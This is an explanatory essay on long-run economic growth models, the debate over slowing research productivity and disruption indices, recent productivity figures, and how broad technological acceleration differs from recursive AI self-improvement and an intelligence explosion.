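He gives an example of why an economy might accelerate. The economy starts with one unit each of labour, capital, skills and technology, and produces one unit of output. Over a generation, people invest enough to double all four inputs. Doubling labour, capital and skills doubles output, and doubling technology doubles it again, so output rises to 4. Investment in the next generation is four times as large, so it adds four units to each input instead of one. Each input triples from 2 to 6, and output rises ninefold to 36. In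 the standard growth model, which Robert Solow developed in the 1950s, technology improves at a fixed rate whatever people invest, so this acceleration disappears.

Roodman fitted his model to the data and ran it thousands of times with different random events. In one run, output became infinite before 3000 BC, while in others it had not done so by AD 5000. When the runs started from actual output in 2019, the median date at which output became infinite was 2047, with a 95% range of sixteen years either way. That range accounts for random events and uncertainty about the model's parameters, but not for the possibility that the model itself is wrong.

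Roodman tested this assumption by fitting the model to data up to a given date and comparing its range of forecasts with what happened next. Output in 1820 was at the 95th percentile of the forecasts, and output in 1870 and 1913 was also above the 90th. The model therefore underpredicted the industrial take-off, even when the data included its early decades. At all four of his test dates since 1990, growth was slower than the model had predicted.

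If the model were correct, its errors would be scattered at random. Three large errors in a row on the high side, followed by four on the low side, suggest that something changed in the nineteenth century and again in the twentieth. The first change fits Hanson's account better than a single hyperbola. Slow recent growth is a problem for any forecast that continues the hyperbola. AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends* likewise finds that growth over the last half-century has fallen far behind the long-run trend.

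Roodman reads the infinite output in his model as a sign that the economy is unstable and could grow extremely fast or shrink. He does not expect output to actually become infinite, partly because new technologies take time to spread. When he added natural resources to a version of the model without random events, output grew explosively, exhausted the resources and collapsed.

### How much can guesses about antiquity prove?

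Ben Garfinkel, then a researcher at Oxford University, challenged the hyperbolic reading in 2020 in *Does economic history point toward a singularity?* He argued that the figures for ancient times are mostly guesses, and that a few separate jumps would fit them as well as continuous acceleration does.

The guesses are rough. Kremer, Hanson and Roodman all relied on population estimates that Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones published in 1978, which depend on archaeology and anthropology for dates before about 200 BC. McEvedy and Jones wrote that "we haven't just pulled numbers out of the sky. Well, not often." The early output figures are largely derived from population figures, so a curve fitted to ancient output is largely fitted to ancient population. Roodman's figure for 10,000 BC is 4 million people multiplied by a subsistence income of $400 a year. Hanson used a series by the economic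 historian Brad DeLong, who estimated incomes in earlier periods from how fast the population was growing.

Taken at face value, the estimates do not show steady acceleration. Population rose from 50 million in 1000 BC to 170 million in AD 1, or about 0.12% a year, but only to 265 million over the next thousand years, or about 0.04% a year. Under hyperbolic growth, the rate should have risen with population. Instead it fell by almost two-thirds, which looks more like a burst of growth followed by a plateau. However, the AD 1 figure is uncertain. If the true population was 115 million, about a third lower, growth was the same in both millennia and the slowdown, the main exception to the pattern, disappears.

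Kremer had anticipated part of this objection. He argued that random errors should hide a link between population and growth, because underestimating the population in one period exaggerates the growth that follows, which makes small populations seem to grow fast. He got similar results with three other sets of estimates. When he gave short, noisy periods less weight, he also found a statistically significant link in every sample that began a million years ago and ended after 4000 BC. These are good answers to the claim that random error produced the pattern, but they are less convincing against errors that the different estimates share, since everyone who estimates the population of 5000 BC has very little evidence.

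Roodman replied to Garfinkel that the argument needs an explicit account of randomness. If someone attributes every gap between a curve and the data to unexplained error, any curve will fit. A model needs an estimate of how large the deviations should be before anyone can tell whether they count against it. But Roodman also conceded that, because the data are so bad, elaborate mathematics may offer no more insight than an informal debate.

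Even if Garfinkel's objection is right, growth has sped up greatly overall, since no plausible correction would make growth in 5000 BC as fast as growth in 1900. The objection matters for forecasts. If growth has always risen with the size of the economy, the recent steadiness is the exception, and acceleration might resume once whatever interrupted it is gone. If growth instead rose in a few separate jumps, the next one depends on an invention or a social change that may never happen, and two or three earlier jumps are little help in predicting when to expect it. *Accelerating Socio-Technological Evolution*, for instance, extrapolates a hyperbolic model to a singularity around 2040, but there is little reason to expect that date if separate jumps produced the curve.

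### How falling birth rates broke the loop

Population can grow hyperbolically only while better technology keeps adding people at an ever faster rate. Kremer's full model explains why this had to stop.

A population needs time to grow when food becomes more plentiful. While technology improved slowly, births kept up, and income per person stayed close to subsistence. As the population grew, technology improved faster, until people could no longer multiply quickly enough to use up the gains and income per person rose. At low incomes, more children are born and survive when income rises. At higher incomes, people tend to have fewer children, because parents with higher wages give up more income for the time they spend on children, and they also spend more on each child's education. Population growth therefore peaks and then declines, a change that demographers call the demographic transition.

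Von Foerster and colleagues had expected that only a deliberate control mechanism, a "peoplo-stat", could slow population growth, and mentioned heavy taxes on families with more than two children. In most countries, birth rates fell as incomes rose, without any such mechanism. Kremer's explanation came after the slowdown, though, so the slowdown doesn't count as a successful forecast by his model.

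Open Philanthropy dates the break in the loop to about 1880 and says that growth has been roughly constant since about 1900. This seems hard to reconcile with world population growth, which kept speeding up until 1968. The likely explanation is that birth rates fell first in the richer countries, which did most of the inventing, while population growth elsewhere was still speeding up. This would also explain why, as Davidson (2021) notes in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, world output has accelerated greatly over ten thousand years but income per person in the leading economies has grown at a steady rate for the last 150 years.

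Jones's version of the idea production function shows what happens after the break. If population grows at a constant rate n and φ is below 1, the growth rate of technology settles at

λ × n ÷ (1 − φ).

Kremer found that λ = 6/5 and φ = 2/5 would match both the long acceleration and the modern period. With these values, if population grows by 1% a year, the formula gives exponential technology growth of 2% a year. If population growth halves, technology growth eventually halves too, and if population stops growing, technology growth gradually falls towards zero. A country can postpone this slowdown by moving a larger share of its people into research, but that share cannot exceed the whole workforce.

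The old acceleration could return only if some other source of ideas grew with output, as population once did. Roodman thinks AI is the most plausible candidate.

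## Did technological progress slow down after 1970?

World output stopped accelerating around 1970, partly because birth rates fell. Some economists argue that technology has also improved more slowly since then, even in the United States, which has more researchers than ever. The best evidence for this comes from productivity statistics. Other researchers have counted inventions, patents and citations, but critics have found serious faults in those counts.

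### Gordon and the inventions of 1870 to 1970

Economists usually gauge technology by total factor productivity (TFP), the part of output that measured labour and capital do not explain. Suppose output grows by 3% in a year while hours worked grow by 1% and the stock of machines and buildings by 3%. If labour earns two-thirds of national income and capital one-third, the extra labour and capital account for about 1.7 points of the growth. The other 1.3 points are TFP growth, which includes better technology but also gains from workers moving to better-run firms and any errors in the other figures.

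The economist Robert Gordon assembled American figures going back to the nineteenth century for his book *The Rise and Fall of American Growth* (2016).

| Period | 1920–1970 | 1970–1994 | 1994–2004 | 2004–2014 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TFP growth per year | 1.9% | 0.6% | 1.0% | 0.4% |

Total factor productivity doubles in 37 years at 1.9% annual growth, and in about 120 years at 0.6%. Its growth partly recovered after 1994 as personal computers and the internet spread, but only for a decade. Output per hour, according to Gordon, grew by about 1.5% a year from 1890 to 1920, 2.8% from 1920 to 1970 and 1.6% from 1970 to 2014. Growth was therefore unusually fast between 1920 and 1970, then returned to roughly its earlier rate.

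Gordon attributes the fast period to a cluster of inventions that changed almost every part of daily life, including electric light and power, the internal combustion engine, running water, modern medicines and the telephone. In 1870 most American families carried water into the house by hand and travelled no faster than a horse or a steam train. By 1970 they had bathrooms, refrigerators, cars and jet travel. Many of these changes, such as getting running water, can happen only once. Gordon thinks progress since 1970 has been narrower, mostly in entertainment, communication and computing. In a 2012 paper he asked readers whether they would rather give up every electronic device invented since 2002 or their running water and indoor toilets.

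Asking people to choose between plumbing and ten years of new inventions shows how much they value plumbing, but it is a poor measure of how fast technology improves, because it compares the whole benefit of one old invention with only a decade of new ones. Life expectancy is a better check. In the United States, it rose by about 21 years between 1900 and 1950 and by about nine between 1950 and 2000. Much of the earlier gain came from preventing deaths in infancy and childhood, and once few children die, little more can be gained that way.

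### More researchers for the same growth

Growth could also have slowed because countries put less effort into research, but the opposite happened. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, compared the growth of technology with the effort behind it, using this identity:

growth rate = research productivity × research effort.

They measured effort by dividing spending on research and development by the average pay of highly educated workers. If a firm spends $30 million and such workers earn $100,000, its effort counts as 300 researchers, even if some of the money buys equipment. If spending and pay both double, effort stays the same. The method also gives less weight to less talented researchers, because they earn less.

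Across the whole American economy, research effort rose 23-fold between the 1930s and the 2000s while growth in total factor productivity fell. Research productivity therefore dropped by a factor of 41, or 5.1% a year. Most of that drop comes from the rise in effort, and slower growth accounts for a factor of less than two.

One objection is that the extra researchers may be spread across more products, with no more people working on each than before. Bloom and colleagues therefore also looked at narrower fields and individual firms.

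| Field | Yearly fall in research productivity |
|---|---|
| Computer chips, 1971–2014 | 6.8% |
| Seed yields | about 5% |
| Deaths from cancer and heart disease | about 5% |
| Individual firms, on average | about 10% |

The clearest case is chips, where the number of transistors per chip kept doubling about every two years, but by 2014 this took an estimated 18 times as much research effort as in 1971. The estimate covers 30 chip makers and 11 equipment manufacturers, and other ways of counting their spending give increases of between 8-fold and 26-fold. Intel's own increase was 347-fold, but this overstates the industry's increase because Intel accounted for only 0.4% of the industry's research spending in 1971.

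### How a steady exponential hides rising effort

Moore's law is a straight line on a logarithmic chart, which makes it look like a process that runs by itself. The chart leaves out the growing number of people needed to keep it going. Research effort rose 18-fold over 43 years, while the number of transistors on a chip doubled about 21 times, so each doubling took roughly 14% more research than the one before.

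If the chip industry had kept its 1971 workforce, each doubling would have taken 14% longer than the last. The first would have taken two years and the tenth nearly seven. By 2014 chips would have gone through about ten doublings, a thousandfold improvement. They actually improved about three-million-fold. This estimate assumes that the difficulty of each doubling depends only on how far the technology has already come.

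Chip design needed more and more researchers even as their computers improved, which is a problem for Kurzweil's argument that better tools are enough to keep technology growing exponentially. But chips did not necessarily improve more slowly. Research productivity can fall for decades while a technology keeps improving at the same rate, as long as research effort grows fast enough, although Price's limit on the number of scientists eventually applies here too.

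The result also depends on measuring progress in percentages. In Equitable Growth's *Should-Read*, a commentator on the paper asked why percentages should be the benchmark. Bloom and colleagues accept that a more accurate title might be "Is exponential growth getting harder to achieve?" Measured by transistors added to a chip each year, the average chip researcher was over 100,000 times as productive in 2014 as in 1971. Across the whole economy, though, TFP rose only about threefold between the 1930s and the 2000s, so even the absolute gain per unit of research effort fell more than tenfold.

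### Huebner's count of innovations

*A possible declining trend for worldwide innovation* (Huebner, 2005) claimed that innovation per person peaked in 1873. Jonathan Huebner, a physicist at an American naval research centre, took 7,198 events since the Middle Ages from a published history of science and technology, divided the number in each year by world population, and fitted a bell-shaped curve to the result. He estimated that technology had reached 85% of its economic limit by 2004 and would reach 95% in 2038.

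His second series, US patents per American, peaked in 1916. Reason (2005) pointed out that it had halved by 1985 but had recovered to 75% of the peak by 1999. Changes in patent law also affect the series, as the Adam Smith Institute's *Are we innovating less?* notes.

Dividing by population creates a bigger problem. An invention doesn't become less useful when more people share it, so the speed of technological change depends on the total number of innovations. Multiplying Huebner's fitted formula by world population gives that total.

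| Year | 1873 | 1900 | 1960 | 1980 | 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Innovations a year per billion people | 16 | 16 | 12 | 9 | 6 |
| World population (billions) | 1.3 | 1.6 | 3.0 | 4.5 | 6.1 |
| Innovations a year | 21 | 26 | 37 | 41 | 36 |

On this curve, the world produced about twice as many innovations a year in 1980 as in 1873, the supposed peak. The average person became less inventive by this measure, which fits the fall in research productivity, but technology as a whole did not slow down for another century. Even the small decline after 1980 may come from Huebner's choice of a bell curve, which has to fall eventually. His estimate of where the limit lies therefore assumes that there is one.

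The index also depends on whether its list of events is reliable. The Adam Smith Institute reports that Michael Woodley compared the index with other lists in 2012 and found a correlation of 0.865 with one compiled by Charles Murray. The pattern is therefore unlikely to come from the compilers' personal taste. But a book has limited space, so all such compilers may include a smaller share of events as inventions multiply. Huebner suspected the opposite bias, because his source listed 37 separate events involving space shuttle flights.

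A review of *A Possible Declining Trend for Worldwide Innovation* (2005) offers another explanation for the decline, which is that people may lose interest in new technology as they grow richer and existing technology meets more of their needs.

### Are papers and patents less disruptive?

A much larger study seemed to settle the matter in 2023. Park, Leahey and Funk, in *Papers and patents are becoming less disruptive over time*, analysed 45 million papers and 3.9 million patents for the journal *Nature*. They scored each one by what later researchers cited over the next five years:

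disruption score = (F − B) ÷ (F + B + R).

F is the number of later works that cite the paper but none of its references, B the number that cite both, and R the number that cite only the references. If F is 5, B is 2 and R is 3, the score is 0.3. The idea is that people stop citing older work when a disruptive paper makes it irrelevant. Watson and Crick's paper on the structure of DNA scored 0.62.

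Average disruptiveness scores for papers fell from 0.36 in 1945 to zero in 2010 in the physical sciences, and from 0.52 to 0.04 in the social sciences. For patents on drugs and medicine, they fell from 0.38 in 1980 to 0.03 in 2010. The number of highly disruptive papers and patents stayed nearly constant, so breakthroughs continued but made up a shrinking share of a growing literature.

Holst, Algaba and colleagues then found a fault in the data (*Dataset Artefacts are the Hidden Drivers of the Declining Disruptiveness in Science*, 2024). If a database lists no references for a paper, B and R are both zero, and a single citation gives it the maximum score of 1. The 2023 analysis included about 970,000 papers and 142,000 patents with that score, but a software bug left them out of the charts that would have revealed them. Holst and colleagues checked random samples of 100 papers and 100 patents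 listed without references, and found that 93 of the papers and 98 of the patents did have some. Entries without references were more common in earlier years, which made older research look more disruptive. Without the maximum scores, the decline almost vanished for papers and shrank substantially for patents.

*Nature* published the criticism in August 2026, together with a reply. In an earlier version of that reply, *Robust Evidence for Declining Disruptiveness*, Park, Leahey and Funk (2025) objected that the critics had sampled papers from a different and poorer database. About a fifth of the items they could match in it were not research, and it included 456 *For Dummies* guides and *The Cat in the Hat Comes Back*. Of 48 sampled papers that were also in the database used in 2023, 45 had their references properly recorded there. Park, Leahey and Funk also applied the critics' statistical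 correction to the 2023 data and still found that disruptiveness fell by 0.082 between 1945 and 2010, close to the gap between an average paper and a Nobel-winning one.

The corrected drop of 0.082 also supports the critics, because it is less than a quarter of the original fall in the average for either the physical sciences (0.36) or the social sciences (0.48). The comparison is rough, since the corrected figure also adjusts for other changes in citation habits. Still, much of the decline reported in 2023 seems to have come from changing citation habits and the way the index treats papers without references, although a smaller decline may be real. In the title of their *Nature* paper, as given in an announcement by their university, VUB, the critics claim only that data faults "can partially drive" the measured decline.

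Park and colleagues also cite nearly 100 other studies that found falling disruptiveness, some of which used measures not based on citations. *Is Innovation Becoming Less Disruptive?* (2026), an inventory of such studies, even includes the critics' paper, because the regressions in that paper still show a statistically significant decline. But with tens of millions of papers, a very small decline can be statistically significant, and studies that share an index may share its faults. Petersen, Arroyave and Pammolli (2025), in *The disruption index suffers from citation inflation*, argue that scores tend to fall because the literature available to cite keeps growing. According to The Economist, they reanalysed the data and found that disruptiveness may even have risen between 2005 and 2015.

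Larrègue and Gingras (2026), in *The disruption index does not measure scientific innovation*, reject the measure altogether. One of the 2023 study's examples supports their doubts. Walter Kohn and Lu Jeu Sham's 1965 method for calculating the structure of electrons contributed to a Nobel Prize but scored −0.22, because people who used it also cited the theorems behind it. Science could therefore progress rapidly even with low disruption scores.

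### What the productivity figures might miss

The productivity slowdown is harder to dismiss, but it too may be partly a measurement error. Output statistics value goods mostly at their price, so they largely miss free services such as search engines and online maps. In a survey by Erik Brynjolfsson, Avinash Collis and Felix Eggers, the median American wanted about $17,500 to give up search engines for a year.

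If that answer is realistic, the missing value is huge. But many Americans already had search engines by 2004, so their value can't explain why measured growth slowed after that. Missing value could explain the slowdown only if statistics miss more now than they did in Gordon's favoured century, and they missed a great deal then. According to a literature review by the asset manager Pictet, GDP leaves out work done at home and probably undercounts the benefits of better health care. It would therefore have missed much of the benefit of washing machines and antibiotics.

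Another reply is that the gains from new technology arrive late. Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson call this pattern the productivity J-curve, because measured productivity dips before it rises. It applies to general-purpose technologies, such as electricity and computing, which many industries can use but only after reorganising their work. Suppose a firm with 100 employees makes 100 units a year. It assigns ten employees to redesign its work around new software, and output falls to 90. The redesign is an investment, much like a new machine, but statisticians mostly don't count it as output, so productivity appears to fall by 10%. When the ten return and the firm makes 115 units, productivity appears to rise by 28%, although it is only 15% above where it began.

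Electricity followed a similar course. American power stations opened in the 1880s, but factories gained little until they replaced the central steam engine and its belts with a separate motor for each machine, and many did so only in the 1920s. For computing, Brynjolfsson and his colleagues estimated that counting the hidden investment would raise the level of American TFP at the end of 2017 by 15.9%. The theory's weakness is that supporters can explain away almost any slump by saying that the gains have yet to arrive. It also doesn't easily explain why productivity growth slowed again after 2004, when computers had been in offices for decades.

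Progress also differs by field. American Affairs' *Technological Stagnation Is a Choice* describes the view that the spread of digital technology has kept people from noticing slower progress everywhere else. The patent record gives this some support, since *The Illusive Slump of Disruptive Patents* (2023) finds that the number of highly disruptive patents has risen since 1980, particularly in information technology.

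### Productivity in 2025 and 2026

The most recent American figures are for labour productivity, or output per hour. Labour productivity usually grows faster than TFP because extra machinery also raises it. The Tribune's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026) reports the official estimates for businesses outside farming.

| Period | Growth, annual rate |
|---|---|
| 2007 to 2019 | 1.5% |
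| Late 2019 to the third quarter of 2026 | 2.2% |
| Third quarter of 2025 to third quarter of 2026 | 2.1% |
| Third quarter of 2026 alone | 3.6% |

The last figure is the most striking but also the least reliable, because quarterly estimates fluctuate and statisticians revise them. They raised the second-quarter estimate for 2026 from 1.4% to 2.1%. Together with the yearly figure, these numbers imply growth of only about 1.4% a year across the last quarter of 2025 and the first quarter of 2026.

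Productivity growth since 2019 has been faster than Gordon expected. According to Bloom and colleagues, he had argued that it would at best return to its rate of 1973 to 1996, which was about 1.5% a year for output per hour. Growth is still slower than in the middle of the twentieth century, so these figures show a partial recovery from the slowdown, not a new acceleration.

Economists disagree about how much of this recovery is due to AI. In February 2026 Brynjolfsson argued in the *Financial Times* that American productivity had grown by about 2.7% in 2025 and that the economy was starting to see the gains on the rising part of the J-curve. The 2.1% growth over the year to the third quarter of 2026 doesn't settle whether there is a surge. AI can't explain all of the improvement since 2019, because ChatGPT appeared only in late 2022.

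Daron Acemoglu estimated in 2024 that AI would raise TFP by no more than about 0.7% in total over ten years. He based this on the share of tasks that AI could profitably take over and the savings measured in early studies, so the estimate could prove too low if AI systems become more capable. That would be less than a tenth of a percentage point a year, too small to detect in quarterly figures that statisticians can revise by 0.7 points.

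## How does broad acceleration differ from recursive self-improvement?

A chemist who uses an AI system to find a better battery material speeds up battery technology but does not improve the AI system. If enough people in enough fields do the same, the result is broad acceleration. Recursive self-improvement is narrower because it requires AI systems to improve AI systems, and the improved systems to carry out the next round. The two are easy to confuse because both can involve technology that speeds up its own development, and both can produce the same steep curve for a time.

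### Good's argument, step by step

*Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) introduced the idea of an intelligence explosion. Its argument does not depend on a historical trend or growth rate.

1. An ultraintelligent machine is one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever.
2. Designing machines is one of those activities.
3. An ultraintelligent machine could therefore design even better machines.
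4. There would then "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, which would leave human intelligence far behind.
5. The first ultraintelligent machine is therefore the last invention that people need ever make, provided it is docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

Good also thought it more likely than not that someone would build such a machine in the twentieth century. He was wrong, but the five steps only concern what would follow if someone built one.

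Step 3 has a small gap because Good compares the machine with any one person, but nobody designs a modern computer alone. A machine could design better than every individual engineer but worse than a company that employs ten thousand of them. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by describing superintelligence as ability beyond that of large organisations. Thousands of copies of Good's machine, working together, might also close the gap.

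Step 4 is much weaker. Suppose the first machine designs one that is 10% more intelligent, which designs one 5% more intelligent than itself, and the gain keeps halving. Every machine designs a better one, but intelligence never gets more than about 21% above where it started. An explosion requires gains that don't shrink this quickly, and steps 1 to 3 don't guarantee that.

An intelligence explosion does not depend on how fast technology was improving beforehand. It could begin during a century of slow progress, and rapid progress would not necessarily lead to one.

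### Vinge and the unpredictable future

Good expected ultraintelligent machines to design all later machines, and asked "who am I to guess what principles they will devise?" Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, made that ignorance the main point of *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993). He argued that the creation of minds greater than ours would be a point where "our models must be discarded and a new reality rules".

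Animals often adapt no faster than natural selection allows, while people can test plans in their heads and solve many problems thousands of times faster. By analogy, he argued that minds running such simulations at much higher speeds would differ from people as much as people differ from other animals, so people could not expect to foresee what those minds would do.

Vinge listed four routes to superhuman intelligence: computers, large networks, close links between people and computers, and changes to human biology. His singularity therefore does not have to start with a machine that designs machines. He expected the new minds to create still greater ones, but a drug that made people far more intelligent would bring about the singularity even before those people created greater minds.

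Broad acceleration is secondary in Vinge's argument. He used the steady improvement of computer hardware to estimate when superhuman intelligence would be created, and wrote that he would be surprised if this happened before 2005 or after 2030. He thought von Neumann had still been thinking of "normal progress" when he spoke of a singularity. Without superhuman minds, Vinge expected only a "glut of technical riches".

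He also wrote that if the singularity were not going to happen, hardware performance would begin to level off in the early 2000s because engineers could not automate the increasingly complex work of design. Clock speeds did stall, but computing kept getting cheaper for at least two more decades without superhuman designers.

Some prediction is possible beyond the singularity, so the claim that nobody can predict anything about it is too strong if taken literally. Someone who cannot foresee a grandmaster's moves can still predict that the grandmaster will beat a beginner. Vinge himself predicted that people would fail to keep superhuman machines confined. Hutter (2012), in *Can Intelligence Explode?*, also expects some general features to be predictable. For example, if many software minds compete, those that seek more computing power will tend to spread.

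### Yudkowsky's three schools

By the 2000s, the word "singularity" could mean Kurzweil's accelerating technological change, Vinge's unpredictable future or Good's intelligence explosion. In a 2007 post on the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's blog, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky separated these into three schools, each with a modest core claim and a strong claim.

| School | Core claim | Strong claim | Advocates |
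|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerating change | Technology feeds on itself, so the recent past understates future change | Change follows smooth curves, so forecasters can date new technologies, including AI | Kurzweil, John Smart, perhaps Toffler |
| Event horizon | Technology will soon improve on human intelligence and make the future very strange | The future after that is absolutely unpredictable | Vinge |
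| Intelligence explosion | Smarter minds can make themselves smarter still | Each improvement sets off more than one further improvement, and superintelligence comes quickly | Good, Yudkowsky |

The core claims support one another. If technology speeds up, AI that surpasses people will probably arrive sooner. Such AI would make the future stranger and could also work on improving itself.

The strong claims conflict with one another. Yudkowsky gives the example of someone who extends Moore's law past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI to make predictions about 2099. If the strong event horizon claim is right, nobody can make such predictions. If the strong explosion claim is right, the old curve will be too slow, because smarter and faster minds will be doing the research. Kurzweil's forecasts for 2049 have this problem. The strong event horizon and explosion claims also contradict each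 other, because saying that superintelligence will come quickly is a prediction about what smarter minds will do, which the event horizon claim rules out.

Yudkowsky compares the strong version of the intelligence explosion to a nuclear chain reaction. If each improvement sets off an average of 0.9 others of similar size, the process dies out after about ten improvements in total, including the first. If each sets off 1.1, the process keeps growing, and the fiftieth round alone contains more than a hundred improvements. The strong version is a claim about AI research, so decades of smooth progress in chips or solar panels would not be evidence for it.

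Writers still use the terms differently. Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012) use "intelligence explosion" and "technological singularity" for the same chain of events, while Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has written about a "gentle singularity".

### Faster thinking and greater intelligence

The term "intelligence explosion" could mean that machines think much faster or much better. Hutter calls a rapid increase in computing resources a "speed explosion" and reserves "intelligence explosion" for a rapid rise in intelligence far beyond the human level.

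He imagines a simulated world inhabited by software minds. If someone speeds up both the minds and their surroundings, the inhabitants notice only that the world outside seems to slow down. At a thousand times the original speed, they get through a year of thought in under nine hours of outside time. They make the same discoveries sooner, but none of them has become more intelligent.

Vinge made a similar distinction between "weak superhumanity", which is human-level thought at high speed, and "strong superhumanity". He asked whether a thousand years of thinking by a very fast dog would add up to a human insight. Solomonoff's scenario, in which computers double in speed at ever shorter intervals, is a speed explosion and leaves open whether the minds running on those computers get wiser.

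Intelligence may also have an upper limit, unlike speed. In noughts and crosses, extra intelligence won't improve the results of a player who already knows the best strategy. Chess also has a best strategy, but finding it by searching to the end of the game takes more computing than anyone can supply, so programs can keep getting closer to it. Hutter thinks the real world is vastly richer than chess, but the formal measure of intelligence he uses, the average ability to achieve goals across many environments, still has a maximum. He doubts that people are already close to it, though he cannot rule it out.

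Speed alone could still matter a great deal for technology. A million human-level minds working a thousand times faster than people could get through an enormous amount of research. However, Genewein and colleagues point out that these minds would still have to run experiments and wait for the results, especially when the experiments involve the physical world.

### One equation, with and without the loop

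Jones's idea production function makes the difference between the two processes exact. Leaving out a constant, it is

rate of change of A = A^φ × R^λ,

where A is technology, R is research effort, and φ and λ set how strongly each of them affects progress.

Suppose first that R grows at a steady rate n for reasons that have nothing to do with A, such as a government that hires more scientists every year. Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate of technology, which is R^λ ÷ A^(1−φ). The top of this fraction grows at λn a year, and the bottom grows at 1 − φ times the growth rate of A. When the two are equal, the fraction stops changing. This is why growth settles, as it did with a steadily growing population, at

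λn ÷ (1 − φ).

With φ = 0.5 and λ = 0.75, the long-run growth rate of technology is 1.5 times n, the growth rate of research effort. If research effort grows by 4% a year, technology grows by 6%. If the government then raises the growth of research effort to 20% a year and keeps it there, technology's growth rate rises towards 30%.

| Years after the change | 0 | 10 | 20 | 30 | 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
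| Growth of technology per year | 6% | 16% | 25% | 29% | 30% |

For the first two or three decades this is acceleration in the strong sense, and someone who saw only those years could easily mistake it for the start of an explosion. But the growth rate levels off because the cause comes from outside. If the government stopped adding researchers once growth had reached 30%, growth would fall to 12% within ten years and keep falling.

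The researchers in this version can even be AI systems. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) puts a fast-growing supply of AI research into a similar equation and calculates that total factor productivity would rise about 50-fold in a decade, equal to more than 300 years of progress at the usual pace. The paper assumes the growth in AI research, so its equation has no loop, even though AI supplies much of the research.

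Now let A stand for the efficiency of AI software, and suppose AI systems do all the research on it. If efficiency doubles, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, so R is proportional to A. Ord uses this assumption, as does Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*. Replacing R with A gives

rate of change of A = constant × A^(φ+λ).

This is Ord's general growth equation with r = φ + λ. Growth speeds up by itself only if φ + λ is greater than 1. In the table, λ is always 0.75, and each case starts with efficiency at 1 and growth at 30%.

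| Years after AI takes over the research | 0 | 5 | 10 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| φ = 0.5 (sum 1.25): growth | 30% | 48% | 120% | 300% |
| φ = 0.5: efficiency | 1 | 6.6 | 256 | 10,000 |
| φ = 0.25 (sum 1): growth | 30% | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| φ = 0.25: efficiency | 1 | 4.5 | 20 | 37 |
| φ = 0 (sum 0.75): growth | 30% | 22% | 17% | 16% |
| φ = 0: efficiency | 1 | 3.6 | 9.4 | 13 |

With φ = 0.5, the curve is a hyperbola that reaches a singularity after about 13 years. With φ = 0, the growth rate falls every year, even though AI systems do all the research on AI and the improved systems carry out each new round. Recursive self-improvement can therefore happen without an intelligence explosion. It still keeps growth higher than it would be with a fixed number of researchers, at 17% in year 10 instead of 7.5%.

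AI research also needs computing power for experiments, and Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, show that this could change the condition. If clever planning can replace experiments easily enough, the condition is still φ + λ > 1. If it can't, and the number of chips is fixed, extra AI researchers have to wait for the same machines, and growth keeps accelerating only if φ alone is greater than 1. Whitfill and Wu find φ > 1 fairly implausible, because a fixed group of human researchers would then be enough to cause an explosion.

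Another difficulty is that AI in this model becomes cheaper to run but never more intelligent, so Ord calls the result an efficiency explosion or a labour explosion. The model also implies that enough first-year computer science students could replace the best AI researcher in the world. Tadepalli (2026) rejects this as implausible in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*. Tadepalli requires both AI's efficiency and the range of research tasks it can do to improve fast enough, and finds that this happens in 49% of simulations.

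### Which feedback loops count?

Engineers have long used computers to design chips. Faster chips run the design software faster, which helps engineers design the next chips. This is a feedback loop, but people write the software, choose the designs and build the factories. Chip makers have also needed more and more researchers to keep up with Moore's law, so the loop could not have sustained itself. It supports broad acceleration, or at least steady growth, but it is not recursive self-improvement.

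The distinction is less clear when an AI system helps to lay out a chip that will run other AI systems. Genewein and colleagues count AI-assisted hardware design among the weak improvement loops that already exist, along with programs that search for better neural network designs. In both cases an AI system improves AI systems. But a better chip doesn't by itself produce a better layout program. If engineers have to write and train the next layout program, they still supply most of what the next round of improvement needs.

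A compiler, the program that translates a programmer's code into instructions a computer can run, comes closer to literal self-improvement. Programmers often write a compiler in the language it translates, so that it can compile itself. Suppose they find a way to make every compiled program run 20% faster. The old compiler translates the new one, which at first runs at the old speed. The new compiler then translates its own code and runs 20% faster. Repeating this step brings no further gain, because the rules for translation haven't changed. The programmers have to think of the next improvement. The compiler has made itself faster at translating code, but that speed doesn't help to discover better ways of translating it.

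The loop ran for much longer in AlphaZero, Google DeepMind's game-playing system, which learned chess, shogi and Go by playing against itself. Better play produced better games to learn from, which improved its play again, until it was stronger than any person. But its design stayed the same. AlphaZero got better at chess without getting any better at designing AI systems, and that kind of improvement can go no further than perfect play.

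Programmers who use AI assistants to build the next AI model fall between broad acceleration and recursive self-improvement. Suppose the assistants double the output of AI researchers once and then improve no further. With φ = 0.5, λ = 0.75 and research effort otherwise growing by 4% a year, the rate of progress jumps from 6% to about 10% a year, then falls back towards 6%, reaching 8.6% after ten years and 6.6% after fifty. The assistants speed up AI research temporarily, as a better microscope might speed up biology.

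If each new model also makes a better assistant, the size of the boost depends on how much of the work people still do. Suppose AI does a fixed share s of the research tasks, while people do the rest and their number grows by 4% a year. If extra effort on some tasks can partly make up for a shortage on others, total research is proportional to

(number of people)^(1−s) × A^s,

and progress settles at λ(1 − s)n ÷ (1 − φ − λs), where n is now the growth in the number of people.

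| Share of research tasks that AI does | 0 | 25% | 50% | 60% | two-thirds or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly progress settles at | 6% | 7.2% | 12% | 24% | no fixed rate |

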